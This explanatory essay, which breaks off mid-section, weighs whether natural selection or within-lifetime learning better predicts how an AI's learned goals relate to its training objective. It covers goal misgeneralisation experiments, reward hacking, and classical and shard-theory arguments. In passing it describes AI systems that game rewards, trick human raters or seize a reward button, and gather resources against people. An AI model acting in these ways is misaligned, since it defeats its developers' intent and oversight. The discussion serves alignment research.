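# Is human evolution a good model for AI systems that understand their training objective without caring about it?

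## Natural selection and AI training: the two processes compared

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety about what an AI system will pursue once training has made it capable. Natural selection shaped humans by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how far an organism's traits spread its genes. Biologists have identified this standard, but people who learn about it still care about other things. In classical arguments for AI risk, humans are the known case of an optimised mind that understands its objective without caring about it, and advanced AI could turn out the same way. Other researchers doubt the comparison and argue that training a neural network is more like what one person learns in a lifetime, or a breeder's work on a line of dogs. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of biology and machine learning, and care with the word "objective",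 which people in this debate use for at least three different things.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population have heritable differences that affect how many offspring they leave. Gene variants that increase that number become more common in the next generation. Whether a variant spreads or dies out depends on how its carriers reproduced in the conditions they met. Future conditions have no influence, and organisms do not need to understand the process.

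Counting only an individual's own offspring misses some of the copies of its genes that are passed on, because relatives carry the same genes. A gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread through the sister's young. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains that it doesn't matter whether the gene is in the helper or the helped, so long as it leaves more copies than the alternative version does. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton used this point to build a measure called inclusive fitness. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, describes it as a property of an individual organism: the sum of the effects its behaviour has on its own and its neighbours' reproductive success, each weighted by relatedness. Offspring that an animal owes to a neighbour's help are credited to the neighbour, which prevents double counting.

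Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when rb − c > 0, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient (½ for full siblings, ⅛ for first cousins), b is the recipient's gain in reproductive success and c is the helper's loss. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those are the break-even numbers, since 2 × ½ and 8 × ⅛ both equal 1.

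Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, followed a Yukon population for 19 years and found five adoptions among 2,230 litters. In one, a female with four young of her own took in an orphan whose relatedness to her, estimated from genetic markers, was 0.368. A fifth juvenile in the nest lowers every juvenile's chance of surviving to spring. Calculating from the published results gives about 0.212 for the orphan's chance of survival in its new nest (b) and about 0.070 for the loss to the female through her own four (c). Her net gain, rb − c, was therefore about 0.078 − 0.070, or 0.008. If the orphan had been related to her by only ⅛, rb would have been 0.027, less than the loss through her own young.

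The margin is thin. Break-even relatedness in this nest was about 0.33, but the family tree alone guaranteed only 0.25, and the genetic estimate has a standard error of 0.158. The wider pattern is firmer. All five adoptions were between kin, while only two of the 29 other orphaned litters with a possible foster mother nearby had one who was kin. Support from other species is good but not uniform. *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) reviewed twelve field studies that measured r, b and c. In ten of them, helping reduced the number of offspring the helpers had themselves. Among those ten, the rule held in five, held in some years or group sizes in three, and failed to explain the behaviour in two.

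Squirrels do not calculate rb − c. Gorrell and colleagues do not know how a female judges her relatedness to an orphan. They suggest, but have not tested, that she goes by the orphan's mother, whom she had learned to recognise before the mother died. *Biased escorts* notes that social insects typically tell nest-mates from outsiders but do not distinguish closer from more distant kin among their nest-mates. Behaviour that relies on a cue such as a shared nest can spread even if the cue does not track relatedness exactly, as long as the two go together often enough. People debating AI call such a stand-in a proxy, meaning something that went along with the objective during selection or training and that the organism or system pursues in its place.

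Inclusive fitness is also less exact than the phrase "evolution's objective" suggests. Hamilton's definition makes sense only if effects on reproduction can be added together, so that each effect can be credited to one individual. Birch argues that real populations meet this condition approximately when selection is weak, and probably never exactly. Biologists reconstruct the standard from what spread, whereas a training objective is a formula or scoring program that somebody chose.

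### Pretraining, gradient descent and reward

An artificial neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. Developers choose a score and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve it, rather than setting them by hand.

For a language model the first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text continues with "mat", and the network had given "mat" a probability of 5 per cent. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is then −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50 per cent it would have been about 0.7. Gradient descent works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

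θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. Repeating these steps over an enormous body of text produces a network that predicts text well and has learned whatever grammar, facts and reasoning habits help it do so.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The system acts, by writing an answer or making a move in a game, and a person, a program or another network turns the result into a number, the reward. In the family of methods known as policy gradients, the update in its simplest form is

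θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. A positive R makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative R makes it less likely.

In this formula, R scales a change to the network's parameters after the action is over. It is not part of s, the network's input, unless the developers put it there. Reward can therefore reshape a network throughout training without the network ever receiving a signal that represents reward, let alone wanting one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

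Natural selection and gradient descent both accumulate small changes that improved a score under past conditions, and neither requires its product to contain any representation of that score. But selection changes genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas gradient descent changes the network directly. How much this difference weakens the analogy is one of the main points in dispute.

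### Three things called "the objective"

Suppose a company wants a robot to keep its office tidy, and a supervisor presses a reward button whenever the robot drops rubbish into a bin. The reward depends on rubbish going into bins while the supervisor watches, so a robot that emptied a bin onto the floor and refilled it would score well without making the office any cleaner. The trained robot's goal is separate from both the company's aim and the reward. The robot might pursue full bins, clean floors, or the supervisor's approval, or it might have no coherent goal.

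*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the standard vocabulary for this. It distinguishes the developers' intended goal from the training objective and the learned goal. The training objective, which the paper calls the "base objective", is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. The learned goal, or "mesa-objective", is the criterion by which the trained system chooses among possible actions. Some systems have no learned goal in this strict sense. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a designer optimised it for that, but it has no goal of its own. A neural network has a mesa-objective only if it runs some internal search for outcomes that score well.

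Training objectives differ from developers' intentions because intentions are hard to write down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward language-model agents for appearing to produce a correct result rather than for producing one. Scoring well in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking.

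An agent can also learn a goal that differs from a flawless training objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving right had always led to the coin in training, so the agent had been rewarded equally for pursuing either goal. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), measured the agent's indifference to the coin. The agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The experimenters thought the small difference might come merely from avoiding lava and monsters.

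The moved coin is an instance of distribution shift, a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes such shifts as often inevitable, because robots wear out and people get in their way. Under training conditions, a proxy and the training objective lead to the same actions, so no test under those conditions can distinguish them.

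Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be simpler than the objective or to come up more often, and they give the example of humans caring about food and love rather than number of descendants. Another of their agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, treating a means as something like an end. The CoinRun agent, however, improved greatly when the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. This remedy requires someone to anticipate the shift, and no one does that in natural selection.

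### Knowing an objective without pursuing it

Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent understood what its reward was for. People can understand inclusive fitness, so the analogy with human evolution concerns a stronger condition, knowing without caring, in which the system represents an objective correctly but is not motivated to pursue it.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) comes a step closer. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the outset. During training it shared the environment with an expert bot that took the right route, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. This time the agent's observations included its past reward, so at every step it had information that something had gone wrong. It kept following and kept losing points, though it would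 have lost none by standing still. But the agent may never have connected the falling score with its choice of route, so its access to the reward signal does not show that it understood it.

Turner's thought experiment, applied to the office robot, is that the robot becomes clever enough to work out that button presses shaped it and that it could press the button itself. Training has strengthened its decisions to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to a bin. The thought "this will get the button pressed" played no part in those decisions, so training never strengthened it. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would change its motives and leave more rubbish on the floor. It knows the training objective as a fact about its past, and that fact gives it no reason to press the button. Knowing what the developers intended might also fail to motivate it. The robot might read the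 company's memo about tidy offices, use it to predict when the supervisor will complain, and carry on filling bins.

Turner's essay includes a usable test of whether a system pursues reward. It does if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. High scores in training are not enough to show this, because reward and task completion almost always occur together there, and a system with some other goal might also earn high scores as a means to that goal.

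Whether real systems resemble the robot is an open question. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner limits his opposing claim to policy-gradient methods and grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now build most of the systems at issue. Such a model has already absorbed a great deal of text about rewards, tests and what developers want, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

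The robot therefore shows only that a system can understand its objective without caring about it. How often this will happen in practice, and what the system will care about instead, are empirical questions, and researchers have looked to nature for a precedent. They disagree about which natural process best predicts how a system's learned goal will relate to its training objective and to its developers' intention: natural selection acting on a species, experience and reward acting on a single brain, or a breeder choosing which animals mate.

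## The classical case: people understand fitness and do not pursue it

The classical case for AI risk uses natural selection as its precedent. It was made mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about advanced AI.

### From taste buds to trained networks

The argument began as a point about biology, which the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides summed up: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* explains their reason, which is that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. The wiki adds that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and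 cheeseburgers distasteful.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, describes the taste bud as a molecular sensor that acts on the brain's reinforcement circuitry and makes people want more of what they have just eaten. It exists because, over thousands of generations, ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and reproduced. Today the same sensor can lead someone to want chocolate, eat it, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced it. Overeating is too recent for selection to have changed the sensor. Yudkowsky compares it to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. The essay discusses organisms and tools and draws no conclusion about AI.

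His companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), adds that animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason far ahead. No such animal could work out that eating fat now would help it live through the winter and breed in spring, but it ate fat anyway because fat tasted good. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what already felt rewarding. Biologists made the concept of inclusive fitness explicit only in the twentieth century, and the people who learned it already had their motives. Yudkowsky thinks that a creature caring purely about fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it believed that food was necessary for reproduction, and would give up sweets once they did harm.

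Hubinger and colleagues applied the example to machine learning in 2019, in the paper that introduced the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective". They describe natural selection as an optimiser that produced another optimiser, the human brain, whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it. They ask when a training process would do the same, and suggest that this depends partly on how long a description of the goal the brain would need.

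The comparison is central to Yudkowsky's case for pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website that lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the sixteenth item, he argues that even training hard on an exact loss function does not make a system represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in new conditions. His evidence is that people do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, and he calls this "the only case we know about". In the same year, Soares called the comparison "the central analogy" in a post on the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new fields at once while its good behaviour does not.

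### The argument as premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one criterion, inclusive fitness, over a very long time.
2. It produced minds that can plan and that eventually came to understand the criterion.
3. These minds pursue proxies, such as sweet food, sex and affection, which went along with fitness in ancestral conditions. Learning about the criterion has not made them adopt it.
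4. New abilities have given people ways to satisfy the proxies without serving fitness, and people use them.
5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. It keeps changes that improve a score, and does not install the score as a goal.
6. A generally capable AI that comes out of such training will therefore have goals other than its training objective, and the difference will show when it gains new abilities.

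Soares defends premises 2 and 3 with a story about apes. An ape eats because it is hungry and mates because it feels good, and it cannot reason about fitness. Its human descendants can, so someone today could eat dinner purely because she had calculated that the meal would help to spread her genes. Soares points out that people did not switch to this kind of motive when they became able to. They kept hunger and pleasure, invented condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and make them calculate fitness instead. Someone who had watched only the apes would have seen appetites that served fitness quite well, and might have expected greater intelligence to make them serve it better.

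According to *AGI Ruin*, greater intelligence improves a creature's beliefs but not its goals because only beliefs get corrected. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and since there is roughly one right answer about how the world works, any process that rewards success pushes minds towards it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that differs from the objective, as long as it leads to the same actions. Yudkowsky argues that this is why human reasoning carried over from the savannah to Moon landings, while the connection between human goals and fitness held only under the conditions in which selection had tested it. He expects the same asymmetry from any outer optimization process of this general kind, including gradient descent.

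In his compressed account of a 50,000-year human take-off, farming arrived about 40,000 years in and did not immediately break the link between human behavior and fitness. Contraception and much other technology came in a burst near the end, too fast for selection to respond. He draws the lesson that if AI follows this course, developers could test a series of weaker systems, find nothing wrong with any of them, and learn little about the first dangerous one.

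Premise 5 takes the argument from biology to AI, and it attracts most of the criticism. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, meaning that training can pass much more detail into a network than selection can pass into a genome. He replies that these critics rely on examples in which no outer process produced a general intelligence and neglect the one in which an outer process did. He is right that the human case is unusually relevant. But if the bottleneck caused the human outcome, the case is weak evidence about a process without one. Settling this requires comparing the two mechanisms, not just counting precedents.

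### Ice cream, sucralose and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its best-known form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", begins with selection for calorie-rich food, which gave people a taste for sugar, fat and salt. Yet many people prefer ice cream, which is frozen and has fewer calories for its weight, to bear fat with honey and salt, which one might expect them to love. Some deliberately eat sucralose, an artificial sweetener that tastes like sugar but doesn't provide its energy. A post on a Bucknell University course site recounts the chapter's story of an alien who knows how humans lived and evolved and tries to predict their favourite food, but never guesses ice cream.

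Sucralose separates a proxy from what it stood for. A liking for sweetness spread because sweet food contained energy, and some people now want the sweetness without the energy. Contraception separates sex from reproduction in the same way. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026), which criticises the book, condenses the whole chapter into the contraception example, in which selection optimised people purely for reproductive fitness and they don't mind wearing condoms. Contraception is the better evidence, because a dieter who chooses sucralose where food is plentiful may be healthier for it, so the choice does not clearly reduce fitness.

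The ice cream example is meant to show that the outcome is hard to predict, but the difficulty depends on the precision required. Nobody could have deduced ice cream itself from the life of a hunter-gatherer. But Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay describes it as a "superstimulus", with more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. An alien who predicted only that rich humans would manufacture very sweet, fatty foods would have been right. For AI, the question is whether developers can predict what matters to them, which is roughly whether the system will treat people well.

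Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a liking for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily. He argued that the invention of Oreos and Doritos turned a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them in their original environment into a large one. He therefore does not take the helpfulness of today's AI systems as a sign of how later ones will behave.

In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer many readers' objection that people do want children, so selection cannot have failed completely. They note that people compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. How far people neglect fitness overall is a question for biologists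 and demographers, but Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply does not depend on birth rates. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to illness and lives longer in good health, with the same personality. They expect that once the treatment was cheap and reliable, nearly all parents would eventually accept it. That would mean parents care about their children and have no real attachment to the genes.

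The authors then apply this to AI. Suppose training gives an AI a concern for friendliness that resembles people's concern for genetic fitness. They expect the AI eventually to invent things that are to friendliness what birth control and DNA-free children are to fitness, and they call the result "a pointless shadow" of what anyone would wish. They think that even if a few AIs out of many might care about people a little, this too would mostly go badly. In an earlier post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers to imagine being killed and replaced by an entity that uses their atoms to maximise the inclusive fitness of their genes. Someone who cared about fitness above everything would think this close to the best offer possible, but he expects most people to find it abhorrent. He separates this claim about humans, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from the stronger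 claim about AI.

The story of the DNA-free children is a plausible forecast, but it rests on intuition. Its bearing on AI is less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because the parents in it still love and care for their children. If human welfare corresponds to the DNA, the comparison implies that a powerful AI will one day discard it, but if human welfare corresponds to the child, the AI will keep caring for people, by means its developers did not foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares choose the DNA because that is what selection favoured. However, developers might be content with an AI that cared about people but not about the formula used to score it in training.

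### How much the human case supports

The weaker conclusion people draw from the argument is that selecting for X does not necessarily produce something that wants X. The much stronger one is that it usually does not, and that nobody can predict what the product will want instead.

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* states the weak reading for machine learning as the claim that if a learning algorithm's reward function is X, the models it creates need not explicitly desire X. The post considers this obviously true, and trivially so for most animals, which have no idea what inclusive fitness is. In the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, its author also accepts a weak form of the argument and observes that people often conflate it with a stronger one. A comment on *Have we really forsaken natural selection* adds that selecting for fitness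 did not produce creatures that robustly pursue it, so a change in the environment can badly break the connection between what they pursue and fitness.

The weak reading is enough to refute the claim that training always instils its objective, since that takes only one counterexample. It also justifies asking AI developers for evidence, because a developer cannot infer that a model wants what its training objective rewards from the model's high scores or its accurate description of that objective. But the weak reading does not establish how likely a given model is to go wrong, and it is compatible with careful training usually coming close to instilling its objective.

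If the strong reading holds, developers should expect any highly capable system to have goals they did not choose, and a better training objective will not solve the problem. Yudkowsky adds the claims that AI will become far smarter than people and that almost any goal gives such a system reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. From all three, he concludes that building such a system would kill everyone.

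Hubinger and colleagues need only the weak reading, since they study the conditions under which a learned goal departs from the training objective. Item 16 of *AGI Ruin* relies on both readings. The weak one is enough to challenge proposals that assume training transmits the objective perfectly, but Yudkowsky also writes of "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the human outcome again. Soares's sharp-left-turn post defends the strong reading, since he expects good behaviour to fail when abilities spread. The 2025 book also defends the strong reading. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, quotes its statement that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what they get, and objects that the book uses an analogy with ice cream and peacocks' tails in place of evidence.

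That complaint has some force, because the human case cannot establish the strong reading by itself. One lineage shows that an outcome is possible but very little about how common it is, so the rest of the support has to come from theory. Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals shows that many different goals can fit the same training, but not which of them a learning process will find. If gradient descent tends to find the intended goal early, it doesn't matter that countless wrong ones exist. Yudkowsky asserts instead that the first workable solutions a limited search finds do not have the objective as their goal, and that good values have no simple core that would make them easy to find. Experiments on trained networks can provide evidence for or against these claims about how learning works.

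### Training for X and getting X

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir offers human evolution as his empirical evidence. Simplicia, who had hoped for evidence about AI, objects that "We train for X and get X" is often simply true, since developers train networks for extremely specific tasks all the time and it works very well. Her favourite example is a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. When researchers examined its internal workings, they found that it had learned a real algorithm for modular addition.

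Doomimir replies that such a success depends on the training examples, the situations in which the system is later tested, and the search method that found the solution. The shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly for all inputs up to some enormous number will probably be correct beyond it as well. We cannot infer from this whether a system trained to please people will want what they hoped it would want. In the human case, the first solution that a local search over mutations found did not keep maximising fitness in the modern world.

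Simplicia agrees with all of this. She has never believed that training copies its objective into a system. She believes that people can learn which training setups produce which motives, and choose accordingly. She also doubts that "fitness" is the right description of what evolution selected for. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, evolution selected for mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease, and modern people still care about many of these things. She thinks the gap between fitness and what people want looks so wide because selection depended only on which genes survived, not on how they survived. Developers, by contrast, can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want.

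The two also disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers provide the reward. Doomimir thinks it optimises systems to seem good to the raters. Simplicia grants that an exhaustive search for the program that got the reward button pressed most often would be terrifying, because a capable enough program would trick the raters or seize the button. But actual training strengthens behaviour that has already earned reward, often with a penalty on answers that the pretrained model would almost never have given. She thinks that lightly steering a model that mostly imitates human text is much less dangerous than such a search.

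Doomimir's best reply is that humans in the ancestral environment would also have looked like a success. Simplicia thinks that aliens studying those humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. Doomimir concedes that sane aliens could have, and says the same aliens could predict what today's language models will end up caring about, which he gives as three untranslatable words. He is then no longer claiming that the results of training are unpredictable in principle, only that people don't currently know enough to predict them. Davis wrote these lines for a character he disagrees with, but they fit Yudkowsky's stated position. *AGI Ruin* explicitly denies that alignment is impossible, and estimates that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in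 six months.

Their last disagreement is about how precisely developers must get a model's goals right. Doomimir supposes that a future worth having requires them to get 100 bits of information about goals exactly right, one possibility in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. Making a model behave in a more human way might get a few of those bits right. He compares the task to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a crude text generator on the surviving ones. Simplicia wonders how much it would matter if the reconstruction were only a plausible approximation. If most of the value survives small errors, developers might have little reason to despair even if the strong reading is correct and they miss their exact target.

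In a later review of his dialogue, Davis writes that Simplicia largely speaks for him. He accepts that the analogy between gradient descent and natural selection is useful, especially for people who have never thought about the subject, but complains that MIRI's recent public messaging goes no further than the comparison. This seems a little too harsh, since in the book's supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection, and its implications for what AIs want, among the questions that the chapter covers implicitly.

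## The shard theorists' case: training resembles learning within a lifetime

Simplicia hopes that developers can learn which kinds of training produce which motives. Shard theorists point out that every child already acquires motives through experience and reward. Quintin Pope, who worked on shard theory with Alex Turner while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, used this point against the classical case. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he accepts that people do not pursue inclusive fitness but argues that we can infer very little about AI from this. He argues that a better precedent is how a person's values develop through their own learning.

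### How reward builds motives

Shard theorists assume that most of the brain's detailed wiring is close to random at birth. The brain then builds up a picture of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. Meanwhile, its innate reward circuitry strengthens whatever thoughts and actions have just led to reward.

For example, a baby whose reward circuitry responds to sugar might grab a carton of juice in front of her and drink. The reward strengthens her impulse to reach for juice she can see. Some months later, she knows the room well enough to remember a carton behind her. She happens to turn round, sees it and drinks, and this time the reward also strengthens turning round when she believes juice is there. Her impulses are now about juice, an object in her picture of the world. As with Turner's office robot, thinking about reward played no part in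 getting it, so the reward did not strengthen that thought. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values".

A shard is a set of impulses that grew out of similar rewards and becomes active in similar situations. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope explained that seeing the packet activates one set of motives, and planning the week's meals activates another, which can lead them to keep the packet out of the house. Someone who always weighed Oreos against physical fitness in the same way would have no reason to do this.

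If this account is right, people normally know about reward without caring about it for its own sake. Adults can learn that they have reward circuitry, and most still want friends, food and music more than they want the circuitry to fire. Pope and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a learner need not adopt the criterion that shaped it. Yudkowsky infers that nobody can predict what it will want instead, while Pope expects its values to have a lot in common with the experiences that brought it reward.

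Pope's reply to the evolution analogy relies on only part of shard theory. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* gives nine of the theory's theses, as listed by a researcher who writes as LawrenceC. The reply needs two of them, that shards generally form around concepts in the learner's picture of the world and that the reward function is a poor description of what the learner is after. It does not need the bolder thesis that goal misgeneralisation, the failure of the CoinRun agent, is not a problem for AI alignment.

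Most of the support for the theory comes from explaining what we already knew about people. When Filan asked for predictions that could turn out false, Pope's example was a fear of tall sunflowers, which the theory could not explain because no innate reward circuit responds to them. People have no such fear. Ruling something out counts in the theory's favour, but nobody expected people to have this fear anyway.

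### The screening-off argument

When people say that evolution produced human values, they run together two relations. One is between the criterion of selection and the values that humans in general ended up with. The other is between a particular person's upbringing and brain and the values that this person acquires. Pope separates them as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on genes and never adjusts anyone's values directly.
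2. Genes influence a person's values by shaping the learning process and the reward circuitry.
3. The learning process and reward circuitry, together with the environment, produce the person's values.
4. Anyone who knew all three would therefore learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of selection.
5. Developers face a question of the same form about AI, namely what values a given learning process, reward function and training environment will produce.

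Statisticians call the relation in the fourth step screening off. Write V for the person's values, L for the learning process, R for the reward circuitry, E for the environment and H for the history of selection. Then

P(V | L, R, E, H) = P(V | L, R, E)

Inheritance works the same way. If a doctor knows both parents' versions of a gene, testing the grandparents will not improve her estimate of the child's chance of inheriting a particular version.

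Filan pointed out that twins adopted by different families often have similar preferences, which seems to give genes a larger role than Pope allows. Pope replied that he does not consider the mind a blank slate. His initial guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment each account for about half, but he thinks genes have their effect mostly indirectly. For example, a person whose reward circuitry responds strongly to sugar will probably grow up to like sweets, though no gene specifies a liking for ice cream.

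In the same interview, Pope described a rat experiment that is harder to reconcile with this account. The experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it. Past reward cannot explain this, because all their experiences with the sprayer had been unpleasant. Pope thinks the rat's brain has an innate predictor that learns which things around it go with a salty taste, and a second innate mechanism that makes those things attractive when the body is short of salt.

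The equation still holds if L includes such mechanisms. But L then includes much that evolved for particular purposes, and AI training has no counterpart to it unless developers add one.

The screening-off argument is valid, but it does not settle which precedent is better. Any later link in a chain of causes screens off the earlier ones. An adult's present brain state screens off her childhood, and a trained network's parameters screen off its training, yet childhood and training remain good guides to behavior. The argument also requires complete knowledge of L, R and E. Nobody has that, so the history of selection still gives useful clues to what is in our reward circuitry. For example, biologists expect the circuitry to respond to sugar because sugar fed our ancestors.

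The argument shows that "evolution → human values" is a chain of two links. Pope still has to show that AI training corresponds to the second link alone. For that he relies on the claim that gradient descent changes the learner directly, as experience does within a lifetime, whereas natural selection does not.

### Billions of learners and one evolution

The claim about mechanisms is the first of Pope's five reasons for relying on human learning:

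- AI training is more similar to human learning than to evolution.
- People provide more evidence in total.
- Their learning covers a wider range of possible learning processes.
- The evidence is easier to get at.
- Evolution could not have made people care about inclusive fitness anyway, because their ancestors had no concept of it.

Pope argues that individual lifetimes provide much more evidence than human evolution does. Our species evolved only once, but billions of people are alive, each with a slightly different learning process, reward circuitry and environment, so each person is a separate observation of how values relate to what shaped them.

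Counting every person separately exaggerates the difference, because people are so alike. Suppose we want to estimate how often learning from reward produces a lasting concern for others, across all the kinds of learner that anyone might build. If any two people's results have a correlation of ρ because of their shared human make-up, n people provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent learners, which is close to 1/ρ when n is very large. Eight billion people would provide as much information as about ten independent learners if the correlation were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5. These correlations are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real one. Evolution ran only once, so it counts as one learner. Pope is therefore still right that people provide more evidence than evolution does, but the ratio is much smaller than billions to one.

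The discount applies to averages and matters less for comparisons between people, where the shared make-up largely cancels out. Identical twins raised in different families have nearly the same genes, so lasting differences between their values are mostly due to experience. Human lives are therefore good evidence of how a change in experience alters values in a brain like ours, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of learners.

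Pope himself points out that human learning occupies a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and that this "greatly limits" what we can conclude from it about AI. But he argues that the evolution of one species is an even narrower sample. In the AXRP interview, he also discusses people who learned under unusual conditions. Blind people receive very different sensory data from sighted people, and some people have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth. Evolution probably did not adapt human learning to either condition, but Pope sees no important moral differences between these people and anyone else. He concludes that human values are fairly robust to changes in the data and in the brain.

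But blind people and people with one hemisphere still have human reward circuitry, and they grow up among other people. Under Pope's post, a commenter called Flow imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up in human society. Pope replied that the snake would probably learn to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, because its reward circuitry would not be like ours. Developers choose an AI's reward function, so AI systems differ from people most in their reward, which varies relatively little among people.

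Whether human evidence carries over to AI also depends on another of LawrenceC's nine theses, that the way values form is "relatively architecture independent". In a note added to the AXRP transcript, Pope cites an experiment that supports something similar for artificial networks. Researchers trained image classifiers with different architectures on different data and found that they learned images in much the same order. Pope takes this as a sign that the data matter more than the architecture. But the experiment measured the order in which classifiers learned images, and did not test whether a brain and a language model would acquire similar motives from similar rewards.

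Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, suggested that Pope had drawn the evolutionary sample too narrowly. Natural selection shaped the values of every animal species, and reinforcement learning began as a theory of how animals and humans behave. Counting animals gives evolution many more cases, but it also helps Pope, because each species adds only one case of evolution and many individual cases of learning within a lifetime. Sourbut also noted that humans may be the only intelligence we know that is general and able to reflect on itself. That restriction rules out other animals as examples of knowing without caring, because an animal such as a beaver has never had the chance to understand fitness.

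Pope also argues that human learning is easier to study than human evolution. Human evolution happened hundreds of thousands of years ago, and researchers remain unsure which selection pressures made people so intelligent, let alone which ones shaped their reward circuitry. Psychologists can observe children as they learn and run experiments with them. Ethics severely limits those experiments, since researchers may not raise children on a controlled schedule of rewards to see what they come to want. AI developers can do this with networks, rerun the training with a different reward, and inspect every parameter afterwards. If ease of study is a reason to prefer evidence from human learning to evidence from evolution, it is a stronger reason to prefer experiments on AI systems to both.

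### What the learner's values are measured against

No matter how many people we observe, we also need to know what their values should match. In a comment on the post, Joachim Bartosik asked what the outer target of human learning is supposed to be. He wrote that if human values are simply whatever humans learn, the fact that humans learned them is uninformative.

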